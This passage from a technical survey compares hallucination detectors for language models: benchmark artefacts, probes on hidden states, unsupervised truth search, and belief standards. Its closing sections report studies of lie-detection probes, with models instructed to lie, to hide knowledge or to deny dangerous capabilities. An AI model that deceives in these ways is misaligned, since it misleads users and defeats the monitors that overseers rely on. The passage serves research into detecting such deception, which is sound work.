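A benchmark for detectors needs wrong answers, which a language model can easily write. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took questions with known answers from existing datasets and had ChatGPT write two plausible but false answers to each, then choose the more convincing one. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the dataset's correct answer is "Conservative" and ChatGPT's false answer is "Labour Party".

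Every right answer comes from the original dataset and every wrong one from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers tended to be slightly fuller, so a classifier can learn to flag fuller answers and score well without using any facts about British politics. This kind of pattern is called a construction artefact. A probe could learn the same pattern, because hidden states carry information about wording as well as meaning.

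Other benchmarks have different artefacts. *HalluMix* (2025) makes its false summaries by randomly pairing real summaries with unrelated documents. If it pairs a summary of a football match with a document about tax law, a detector only has to notice that the topics differ. Models that summarise a document rarely make that kind of mistake, so catching it is weak evidence that a detector would catch ordinary errors.

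### A control that reads only the text

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested how much of the reported progress depends on such artefacts. They ran 22 detectors with Llama-3.3-70B on six datasets, and a few with 11 other models. Their main control measures how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference answer. It uses only the words in each answer, not hidden states, and gives rarer words more weight. If a detector's AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's, they treat the result as a likely artefact. For the highest scores, they also resampled the test data to get confidence intervals and shuffled the labels to check that the AUROC fell to about 0.5.

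The control scored 0.98 on HaluEval. For that dataset and three others, Hussain and Kantarcioglu put both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt, so the hidden states could reflect a comparison between the two. Their probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in this format. When the model wrote its own answers instead, DRIFT scored 0.62, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

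This is strong evidence against results obtained with that format, but not against every result on HaluEval. In their own tests, Li, Cheng and colleagues showed the model one answer at a time, chosen at random. The control also has the reference answer to compare with, which a detector wouldn't have in ordinary use. A detector shown one answer at a time could still pick up on ChatGPT's wording, but the 0.98 doesn't measure how much.

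The next table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors on the three datasets that matter most to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's conclusions. SelfCheckGPT, an output-level method, samples ten more answers and checks whether they contradict the first.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
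| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| MIND | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| INSIDE | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 14 earlier methods. Eight scored 0.56 or lower on TruthfulQA, and all 14 scored 0.55 or lower on RAGTruth. They conclude that most established detectors are near chance once the artefacts are removed, and that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the consistent exceptions. "Near chance" slightly understates the performance of the four methods that scored 0.67 on HaluBench, three of which are in the table.

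SAPLMA and DRIFT probably get their results because both learn from labelled examples in the dataset they are tested on and both use the upper layers. This version of SAPLMA is a logistic regression on one layer, simpler than Azaria and Mitchell's neural network. DRIFT takes hidden states from four layers and gives its classifier the differences between them. A version without the differences did just as well, so they don't seem to matter. Depth does matter, since DRIFT's AUROC on HaluBench with a single layer rose from 0.74 a fifth of the way up the model to 0.90 near the top.

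HaluBench has artefacts of its own, which weaken the case for these two exceptions. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), who created HaluBench in *Lynx*, had GPT-4o alter correct answers to produce the wrong ones in four of its six parts and took a fifth from HaluEval, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the dataset as answers that the model wrote freely. SAPLMA's 0.91 therefore mostly measures how well it recognises errors that another model inserted. The text-only control reached 0.77 on the same data.

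The results on TruthfulQA are also close to the control. DRIFT beats it by only 0.04, less than Hussain and Kantarcioglu's margin of 0.05. SAPLMA beats it by 0.06 with Llama-3.3-70B, but its average over all 12 models is 0.71, barely above the control's 0.69.

### Errors a model reads and errors it makes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report some of the highest probe scores in the literature. They used paired examples, with both the factual and the hallucinated answers supplied by the dataset. The model reads one answer at a time without generating any text, and the probe takes the hidden state at the last token. A plain logistic regression with strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) had an average AUROC of 0.952 across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. None of the 12 more elaborate designs they tried did better,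 and a neural network on the same layer scored within 0.002 of it.

They then looked for the source of this signal. Let δ be the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers minus that of the factual ones. They removed this direction from every hidden state,

h′ = h − [(h · δ) / ‖δ‖²] δ,

and trained the probe again. Its AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as proof that the direction is necessary for detection.

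The collapse follows from the algebra. In the invented example from the first section, the true statements, about Paris and Oslo, have hidden states (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the false ones, about Rome and Lima, have (4, 1) and (2, 1). Removing δ, which is (1, −1), moves both true statements to (2, 2) and the false ones to (2.5, 2.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so the two groups now have the same average. Any linear probe scores one false statement above the true ones and the other below them, or gives all four the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A nonlinear classifier could still separate true from false perfectly by flagging anything that isn't at (2, 2). Removing δ makes the averages coincide in any dataset, and the best logistic regression then gives every number a weight of zero. The collapse therefore can't show that a model stores the signal in one direction.

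A more informative test used only δ from the hidden state and gave an AUROC of 0.834, so the average difference carries much of the signal but not all of it. Accounting for how the numbers in the hidden state vary together, as Marks and Tegmark did, raised the AUROC to 0.920.

The high scores may also come partly from artefacts in the data. One of the three datasets is the dialogue part of HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false replies. Lee, Seo and Lim checked whether the length of an answer gives away its label and found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61. That rules out length as the main explanation, but they didn't run the much stronger check of training a classifier on the words.

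Lee and colleagues also report a limit on their claim. In a pilot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and got 370 wrong. The direction they had found from supplied answers detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. It was almost at right angles to the direction for the model's own errors, with a cosine of −0.095. They therefore restrict their conclusions to the paired-example design, although the paper's title does not. A probe trained on the model's own errors might still detect them, but the pilot shows that the 0.952 result can't be used to predict how well.

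The design is also unfair to output-level methods. On these datasets, perplexity scored 0.533 and P(True) scored 0.660. Perplexity is meant to show whether a model was unsure as it wrote an answer, but the model being tested wrote none of these answers. Fluent text from ChatGPT can have low perplexity whether or not it is true.

### The same answers for every detector

OpenHalDet avoids this problem because each model writes its own answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as correct or hallucinated, left out refusals, and ran every detector on the same answers. Methods that need repeated samples all used the same five samples. The averages for each family of detectors were almost equal (see the first section), but averaging eight white-box methods hides the good ones. The table compares SAPLMA with the best of the nine output-level scores for each kind of task.

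| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: SAPLMA | Llama-3.1-8B: best output-level | Qwen3-14B: SAPLMA | Qwen3-14B: best output-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Summarisation | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Science | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Code | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
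| Tool use | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The comparison favors output-level methods because it uses the best one in each row, and nobody would know in advance which to pick. Even so, SAPLMA did better in 21 of the 32 combinations of task and model, counting the two smaller models that the table leaves out. It did better on question answering, retrieved text and tool use with all four models, although its lead on question answering with Qwen3-14B was less than 0.001. Its lead was clearest in tool use, where the model has to call a program with the right inputs. On mathematics, code and multilingual reading, the best output-level method did better with three of the four models.

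The row for retrieved text comes from RAGTruth, the dataset on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu's SAPLMA scored 0.46. One plausible reason for the difference is that the probed model wrote the answers in OpenHalDet, while RAGTruth's original answers come from various other models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also had only about 400 training examples. Their claim that no method beats chance on RAGTruth isn't settled, especially since one of their own methods, based on the variance of hidden states across ten samples, scores 0.78 in their table.

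OpenHalDet's comparison is still unfair in one way, because SAPLMA trained on 60% of each dataset while the output-level methods had no training on labelled answers. Hidden-state methods that don't train on truth labels had mixed results. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore scored 0.62, HaloScope 0.61 and CCS 0.56, all well below perplexity at 0.76, but the semantic entropy probe matched SAPLMA at 0.81. With Llama-3.2-3B, the semantic entropy probe scored only 0.66, compared with 0.71 for perplexity. So SAPLMA's lead might come from the labels, the hidden states, or both. To separate these effects, a comparison would also have to train output-level methods on labelled answers.

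### Adding a probe to everything else

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this. They first built the best output-level detector they could, then measured how much it improved when they added a probe. The detector has five sources of information:

- which answer the model gave
- the form of the answer, such as its length
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples
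- the prompt

A separate logistic regression learns to predict errors from each source. A final logistic regression combines their five scores into one, which gives the combined baseline S*. To test the hidden states H, Li, Ma and Wang train a probe on them and give its score to the final regression as a sixth input. The gain is

Δ = AUROC(S* + H) − AUROC(S*).

Both versions use the same labelled examples and test questions, so any improvement must come from something in the hidden states that the five output-level regressions didn't capture.

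The experiment used two models on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and must recall its catalogue number. An answer counts as an error if it contains a number that doesn't exist. The second task is multiple choice. For Llama, whose multiple-choice answers come with long explanations, the table uses the baseline version that includes the whole response.

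| Task and model | Output-level baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the open-ended task, the probe performs very well by itself but adds almost nothing to output-level methods. However, this task is a poor test of open-ended writing. Whether a catalogue number exists depends only on the number, and the same numbers can appear in both training and test data, so a classifier can memorize which ones are fake. With Qwen, a classifier using only the catalogue numbers reached an AUROC of 0.983, which left the probe very little room to improve the result.

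The multiple-choice results are more useful. Llama's baseline correctly ranks about 77 out of 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and adding the probe raises this to about 81. The confidence interval for the gain is 0.026 to 0.052, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With Qwen, the probe alone scored 0.829 and the regression on probabilities and samples scored about 0.826. The full combination reached 0.849, so the hidden states seem to contain information about the model's errors that its probabilities and samples don't.

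The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. When Li, Ma and Wang removed token probabilities and repeated samples from the baseline, its score for Qwen on multiple choice fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from adding the same probe rose from 0.029 to 0.257. A study that compared the probe only with the weaker baseline could report a large advantage for hidden states, and a survey that copied the study's numbers into a table would repeat the mistake.

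The gain also depends on the classifier. With a neural network of SAPLMA's original design, it was only 0.0045 for Qwen on multiple choice, and the confidence interval included zero. This is weak evidence against neural networks in general because the network had a limited training budget, but it fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a simple, well-regularised probe is hard to beat.

This figure comes from two fairly small models and one subject. An equally careful test on ordinary trivia, or on long answers with many claims, could well give a different one.

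### Cost and access

The most common practical argument for probes is that they take little compute. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *What are Models Thinking about?* that a detector based on internal states doesn't need to search outside documents or sample repeatedly, and that a company can run it on its own machines without sending data to another service. It can also raise a warning before the model has finished its answer.

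Probes need much less computation than repeated sampling, because a model already computes its hidden states as it writes and a probe adds only a small calculation. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests with a 70-billion-parameter model, SAPLMA took about a tenth of a second per answer once the hidden states were saved. SelfCheckGPT was less accurate and had to generate ten more answers for each question, which took an estimated ten minutes of GPU time.

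Probes save no computation compared with token probabilities, because a model also computes those probabilities as it writes, and perplexity needs no labels. In Li and colleagues' comparison for OpenHalDet, methods that reuse the probabilities from a single answer needed little computation, as did most probes, while sampling methods consistently needed more. The extra samples were more worthwhile for reasoning and code than for question answering.

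Probes also require labelling, which timings leave out. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best results on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled examples, so a single task doesn't need many. But a probe's weights fit only one model's hidden states, so anyone who switches models has to collect new hidden states and train again, whereas P(True) or SelfCheckGPT can be moved to another model the same day. A new kind of task may also need new labels, because probes transfer badly.

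Access often determines the choice between probes and output-level methods before accuracy is considered. Someone who can't read a model's hidden states has to use an output-level method or feed the model's answers to a second, open model and probe that one.

Probes are therefore best suited to a company that runs its own model, gets many requests of the same kind and can label a few hundred answers. They look especially promising for tool use and questions about supplied documents. An output-level method is safer when there are no labels or requests vary unpredictably, and it is also worth trying first on mathematics and code.

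On Li, Ma and Wang's multiple-choice questions, the full combination of the probe and output-level methods raised the AUROC by about 0.02 over the probe alone with both models, but it required six answers to every question instead of one. For many uses, that improvement won't be worth the money. Someone who already collects the samples for another reason can add a probe for very little money and get a somewhat larger improvement.

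## What does the probed direction represent?

The probed direction represents different things in different truthfulness probes. On short factual statements in larger models, it comes fairly close to what the model treats as true. On a model's own answers, probes seem to respond largely to whether the model drew on something it had learned about the subject. Such answers can still be false, because models also learn mistakes. Some probes respond only to a quirk of the dataset or the prompt.

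The competing interpretations of the probed direction are hard to distinguish because they all fit easy examples. "Paris is in France" is true, a language model will treat it as true, people often say it, and the two names often appear together. A probe trained on such sentences could be using any of these properties, so only less ordinary examples can distinguish the interpretations.

| If the direction represents | the probe should |
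|---|---|
| truth | catch errors that the model has learned as facts |
| the model's belief | miss those errors, and give the same score when the model is told to lie |
| what people commonly assert | pass popular myths, even ones the model can correct |
| confidence or familiarity | pass likely-sounding falsehoods and flag unlikely-sounding truths |
| recall of stored knowledge | pass wrong answers that draw on what the model learned about the subject |
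| the correctness of the model's own answer | work on the model's own text but not on anyone else's |
| a feature of the dataset | fail on a new dataset |

A "truth direction" can only represent something in the model that tends to correlate with truth, not truth itself. A hidden state depends only on the model's weights and input text. If everything the model learned indicates that Sydney is the capital of Australia, none of its hidden states can contain the fact that the capital is Canberra.

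The dataset reading is certainly right for some probes. For example, Lee and colleagues built a probe from supplied answers, and its direction failed on a model's own errors. The other readings need more careful tests.

### Did the probe do the work itself?

None of these readings matters if the probe has simply memorised its labels, as a large enough classifier can. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that predict grammar. In the real task, a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears. The same kind of probe then trains on the random labels, and the researcher computes

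selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was only 20 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on this task than neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good argument for keeping probes simple.

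*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* also questions the assumption that the hidden states contribute nothing to success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A pattern that is hard to learn takes more bits, even if the probe eventually learns it.

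A truth probe needs a slightly different control. If each sentence gets its own random label, nothing can predict the labels of new sentences, and the control scores 50% by design. The random labels have to be tied to something that recurs across sentences, such as the country each one mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position in the chain. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

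However, selectivity can't show which reading in the table is correct, because a probe that had learned familiarity instead of truth would also do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that hidden states genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong a conclusion in the case of truth.

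### Likely words and familiar pairs

Marks and Tegmark used negation to test whether the probed direction represents familiarity. The probability that Llama 2 70B gave a plain sentence correlated with the sentence's truth at 0.85 for sentences about cities and 0.95 for sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. When "not" was added, the correlations became −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives France the highest probability of any country. A probe that ranks both plain and negated sentences correctly must therefore use more than the likelihood of the text or the familiarity of the two names.

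Numbers gave a similar result. In Llama 2 13B, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and sentences of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. This would happen if the most prominent feature were whether the first number is bigger. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction, as expected if that feature were truth. In the 7B model, sentences clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". These plots cover only the two directions of greatest variation, so they show which feature is most prominent but can't rule out a weaker truth signal in the smaller models.

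The most prominent feature in a model's hidden states can depend on the token used. When Marks and Tegmark took hidden states from the last word of a sentence instead of the full stop, their plots sometimes grouped sentences by that word, with those ending in "China" in one cluster.

### What an unlabelled search finds

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that looks for a truth direction without labels, rests on the idea that few features besides knowledge are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes–no feature of the questions is just as consistent. Let h be 1 if a question contains the letter q and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs p₊ = h for the "Yes" text and p₋ = 1 − h for the "No" text has the loss

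[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0.

The probe is perfect by the standard of CCS, yet it answers "Yes" to every question with a q in it.

In their second theorem, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues take any probe and, for any set of questions, replace each of its two outputs with 1 minus that output. The probe then gives the opposite answer to those questions, but its loss is unchanged (in a version of the loss that they corrected to be symmetric). So you can't tell from a low loss which questions the probe gets right.

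These theorems show that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe could express them, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they gave Chinchilla-70B film reviews, and the methods had to sort the reviews into positive and negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Two other unsupervised methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

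A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies while classifying other topics well. The other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right topic.

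The Alice experiments are strong evidence against CCS as a way to identify knowledge, but only weak evidence that models keep track of what characters believe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, which requires no representation of anyone's beliefs.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the hidden states still contained the information about the reviews. CCS failed because it had no way to choose that information over something more prominent. The consistency requirement doesn't seem to help much with this choice. CCS agreed more often than two independent methods would with a simpler method that just takes the direction of greatest variation, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons that the simpler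 method is 97–98% as effective as CCS.

Labels solve that problem, but they record the researchers' knowledge, and nobody has a settled way to label the model's. On simple facts, the labels also match popular opinion. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect that features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups and cultures would help a model predict text from the internet, and a probe could pick up one of those features.

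TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, can help test whether a probe tracks truth or popular belief. Probes trained on some of its questions do well on the rest, so hidden states seem to distinguish some myths from facts. But those probes transfer poorly to other datasets, and part of their success may come from the wording of the answers. A probe trained on sentences about cities or chemical elements could still be tracking popular belief.

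### Errors that come from real knowledge

A model asked for Barack Obama's birthplace might wrongly answer "Chicago", where he lived for years, or "Tokyo", which has no particular connection with him. In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) suspected that a probe would detect the second error much more easily than the first.

LLaMA-3-8B was given 12,293 prompts built from the database Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and completed 3,506 correctly. The errors were divided by how much the answer relied on the model's representation of the subject, which gave 1,406 "associated" errors like "Chicago" and 7,381 "unassociated" ones like "Tokyo".

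Correct answers and associated errors arise in much the same way. Early layers build up information about Obama, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and the later layers turn it into an answer. Disrupting any of these steps changed the output a lot in both cases, but much less for unassociated errors. The model's output probabilities were also similarly concentrated for correct answers and associated errors, but spread over many candidates for unassociated errors.

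Cheang and colleagues then trained probes on the last token's hidden state, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Model | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.63 |

This fits the recall reading well and shows how an average can hide the problem. About 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated, so a single probe with both of these AUROCs would score 0.89 on all the errors together (0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69). The associated errors it tends to miss are more common for famous subjects, which people presumably ask about more. For the least popular subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For popular subjects, 14% were associated errors.

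Training a model to refuse questions gave a similar result. After training on examples of unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions where it would have made such an error. It refused 28% of the questions where it would have made an associated error, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it would have answered correctly.

The evidence doesn't fully support Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that language models don't encode truthfulness at all, only patterns of recall. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor for a detector but clearly better than 0.5, so the hidden states do distinguish Chicago from Honolulu some of the time. Part of the contrast between the two kinds of error also follows from how they were defined, since they were separated by reliance on the subject. And every prompt called for a single fact, so the result may not hold for longer answers. Still, Cheang and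 colleagues are right to ask for separate figures for each kind of error, because a single AUROC for all errors can't show whether a probe detects truth or recall.

### Reading another model's mistakes

When a probe on a model's hidden states detects that model's errors, this may not mean that the model knew it was wrong. Two papers from October 2026 weaken that inference by probing an observer, a second model that reads the answer but didn't write it.

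*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used the responses in RAGTruth, which come from six models. An observer model read the supplied material, the question and the response without generating anything. The researchers averaged its middle-layer hidden states over the response and trained a logistic regression on these averages to predict whether the response contained anything unsupported. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. Leaving one of the six models' responses out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02.

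Those figures somewhat overstate how well the probes detect hallucination, because the six models hallucinated at very different rates (9% to 56%), and a probe scores higher if it recognises which kind of model wrote a response. Scored on one model's responses at a time, the best probe averaged 0.857, which is still good. The observer had made none of these mistakes, so the probe can't depend on a model's awareness of its own errors. It probably detects a mismatch between the response and the source, which the observer is also given. Trivia questions come with no source, so the result may not carry over to them.

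Rathmayr and colleagues didn't probe the hidden states of the models that wrote the responses. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared the hidden states of Mistral 7B, which wrote the answers, with those of SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of its size. They used each to find the first token of every hallucinated stretch. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be 0.005 for random guessing because so few tokens start a hallucination. The best classifier scored 0.242 with SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 with Mistral's, while the simplest scored 0.130 with SmolLM2's and 0.172 with Mistral's. The test data contained only 57 of these tokens and the researchers ran each experiment once, so the differences are probably too uncertain to favour either model.

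If a smaller model that only reads an answer can detect the error about as well as a probe on the generating model's hidden states, the probe's success is no evidence of special self-knowledge. The generating model may only be representing what any competent reader could work out from the text. To show self-knowledge, a study would have to find that the generating model's hidden states allow better error detection than those of an equally capable model reading the same text, or that they reveal the error before the text does.

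Observer probes are older than they look. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) had already used one on summaries and short stories. SAPLMA was arguably an observer probe from the start, since the language model only read the sentences SAPLMA was trained on. The view that a probe detects whether the model's own answer is correct therefore can't explain SAPLMA's original results.

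### Decoding is not use

A probe can also decode information that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, both 1 for true statements and both −1 for false ones, and the later layers use only the first. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a probe with weights (0, 1) both have an AUROC of 1.0. Testing on ordinary statements can't tell the two probes apart, because the numbers always agree. That requires an intervention that changes one number at a time, which affects what the model writes only when the first number is changed.

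Marks and Tegmark made such an intervention by swapping hidden states between runs. The model judged the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", but with some hidden states taken from a run that had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. The swap moved the verdict towards "TRUE" when it was made at any of three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, or the position just before the verdict.

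The experiment shows that hidden states can affect the verdict without representing truth. Those at the city's name probably record which city it is, and those just before the verdict probably record which word the model is about to write. Marks and Tegmark chose the end of the statement as the best candidate for a representation of truth because information about the whole statement collects there.

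Their later experiments, which added a direction to the hidden states, have a similar weakness, since a direction for merely likely text worked almost as well as the truth direction in Llama 2 13B. They also measured only how the model answered questions about truth, and a direction that affects whether it answers "TRUE" or "FALSE" may play no part when it writes an essay.

O'Neill and colleagues did measure freely written text. They trained a probe to detect unsupported sentences, then added its direction to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B as the model started to summarise news articles. GPT-4.1 found hallucinations in 86% of the summaries when they steered strongly towards "hallucinated", and in 35% when they steered equally strongly the other way. They describe the direction as causally effective for the model's awareness of hallucination.

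A simpler explanation is that the direction may partly represent new material as opposed to repeated material. The intervention that reduced hallucination also raised the share of repetitive summaries to 84%, from under 5% at the other extreme. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a version of the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it scored as least hallucinated were consistently repetitive. Repetitive summaries have little room for invented facts, so if this explanation is right, intervening on the direction would reduce hallucination without involving any awareness of error.

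A model can also contain information that does not appear in its answer. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported, and measured the probability of "Yes". The AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same observer. This gap suggests that the models represented information that did not appear in their answers. However, a better prompt might close some of the gap, because the probe had learned from 15,090 labelled responses, while the question used a single untested prompt with no examples.

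### When would it count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what conditions a direction would have to meet to count as a belief. An economist can elicit a person's beliefs by paying for accurate forecasts. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of x might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. A person who thinks the probability is 0.7 expects 79 cents for saying so and 70 cents for claiming to be certain, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. A language model can't collect the money, and the prospect of payment may not affect its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal tag that marks statements as true or false and that the model uses in generating text.

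Sceptics reply that a language model only predicts the next word and so can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people still ended up tracking the truth about some things because it was useful. Whether language models do the same is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no. They give four conditions for belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

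| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Scores are mostly right on things the model should know | Good for simple statements, weaker for the model's own answers |
| Coherence | Scores for related statements fit together | Good for negation in larger models, weaker for statements with "or" |
| Uniformity | One representation works across subjects | Fair between topics, poor between tasks |
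| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Some, from interventions that may also change other things |

Meeting one condition isn't enough, since CCS looks only for coherence, and "Banana" and "Shed" were perfectly coherent. The strongest evidence for a belief-like direction comes from large models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where the probes of Bao and colleagues passed the negation test on every topic, but this evidence covers only short factual statements. The evidence is weakest for uniformity, which requires a belief that Paris is in France to be the same belief in a quiz, a conversation and an essay.

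### Truth probes and lie probes

If a direction did represent belief, it could help catch a model lying, but it wouldn't be a lie detector by itself. An ideal truth probe flags false statements, an ideal belief probe flags statements the model believes are false, and an ideal lie probe flags statements the model makes in order to deceive. The examples in the table are statements about the capital of Australia that a model generates or reads.

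| Case | Truth probe | Belief probe | Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "Sydney" by mistake | flags it | passes it | passes it |
| Believes "Canberra", says "Sydney" to mislead | flags it | flags it | flags it |
| Believes "Canberra", reads "Sydney" in someone else's text | flags it | flags it | passes it |
| Believes "Sydney", says "Canberra" to mislead | passes it | flags it | flags it |

The training data for a probe trained on true and false sentences contains no lies, so nothing in it separates the second case from the third. To detect lies, researchers could use a belief probe to look for statements the model asserts but doesn't believe, but this could also flag what a character says in a story the model writes.

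Instructing a model to lie can help test whether a probe tracks the model's belief or its output. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or dishonestly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of plain statements correctly with the neutral prompt but only 10% with the dishonest prompt, so it mostly followed the instruction to lie. Under all three prompts, linear probes could predict the instructed answer from the middle layers. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and reverses its answer in later layers, though they say their probes can't prove this.

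The inference has a gap because each prompt had its own probe, and under the dishonest prompt the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth. A direction that represents truth and one that represents the answer the model is about to give therefore predict the labels equally well, with opposite signs. A better test would be to train a probe under the neutral prompt and apply it unchanged under the dishonest one. Its output should still match the facts if it represents belief, but should be wrong nearly every time the model lies if it represents the coming answer.

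Training probes directly on deception hasn't produced a general lie direction either. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on truthful and deceptive responses, including a set of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. These are the AUROCs of the logistic regression probes about two thirds of the way up the model, alongside those of a probe trained on half of each test set.

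| Kind of lie | Trained elsewhere | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column comes from a more favourable set-up, in which the probe is applied to the hidden state after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Those results do show that the hidden states distinguish each kind of lie from honest answers, at least within one dataset. The score of 0.13 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it means the probe ranked most pairs backwards. Reversing the probe's sign would raise the score to 0.87, but a user would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

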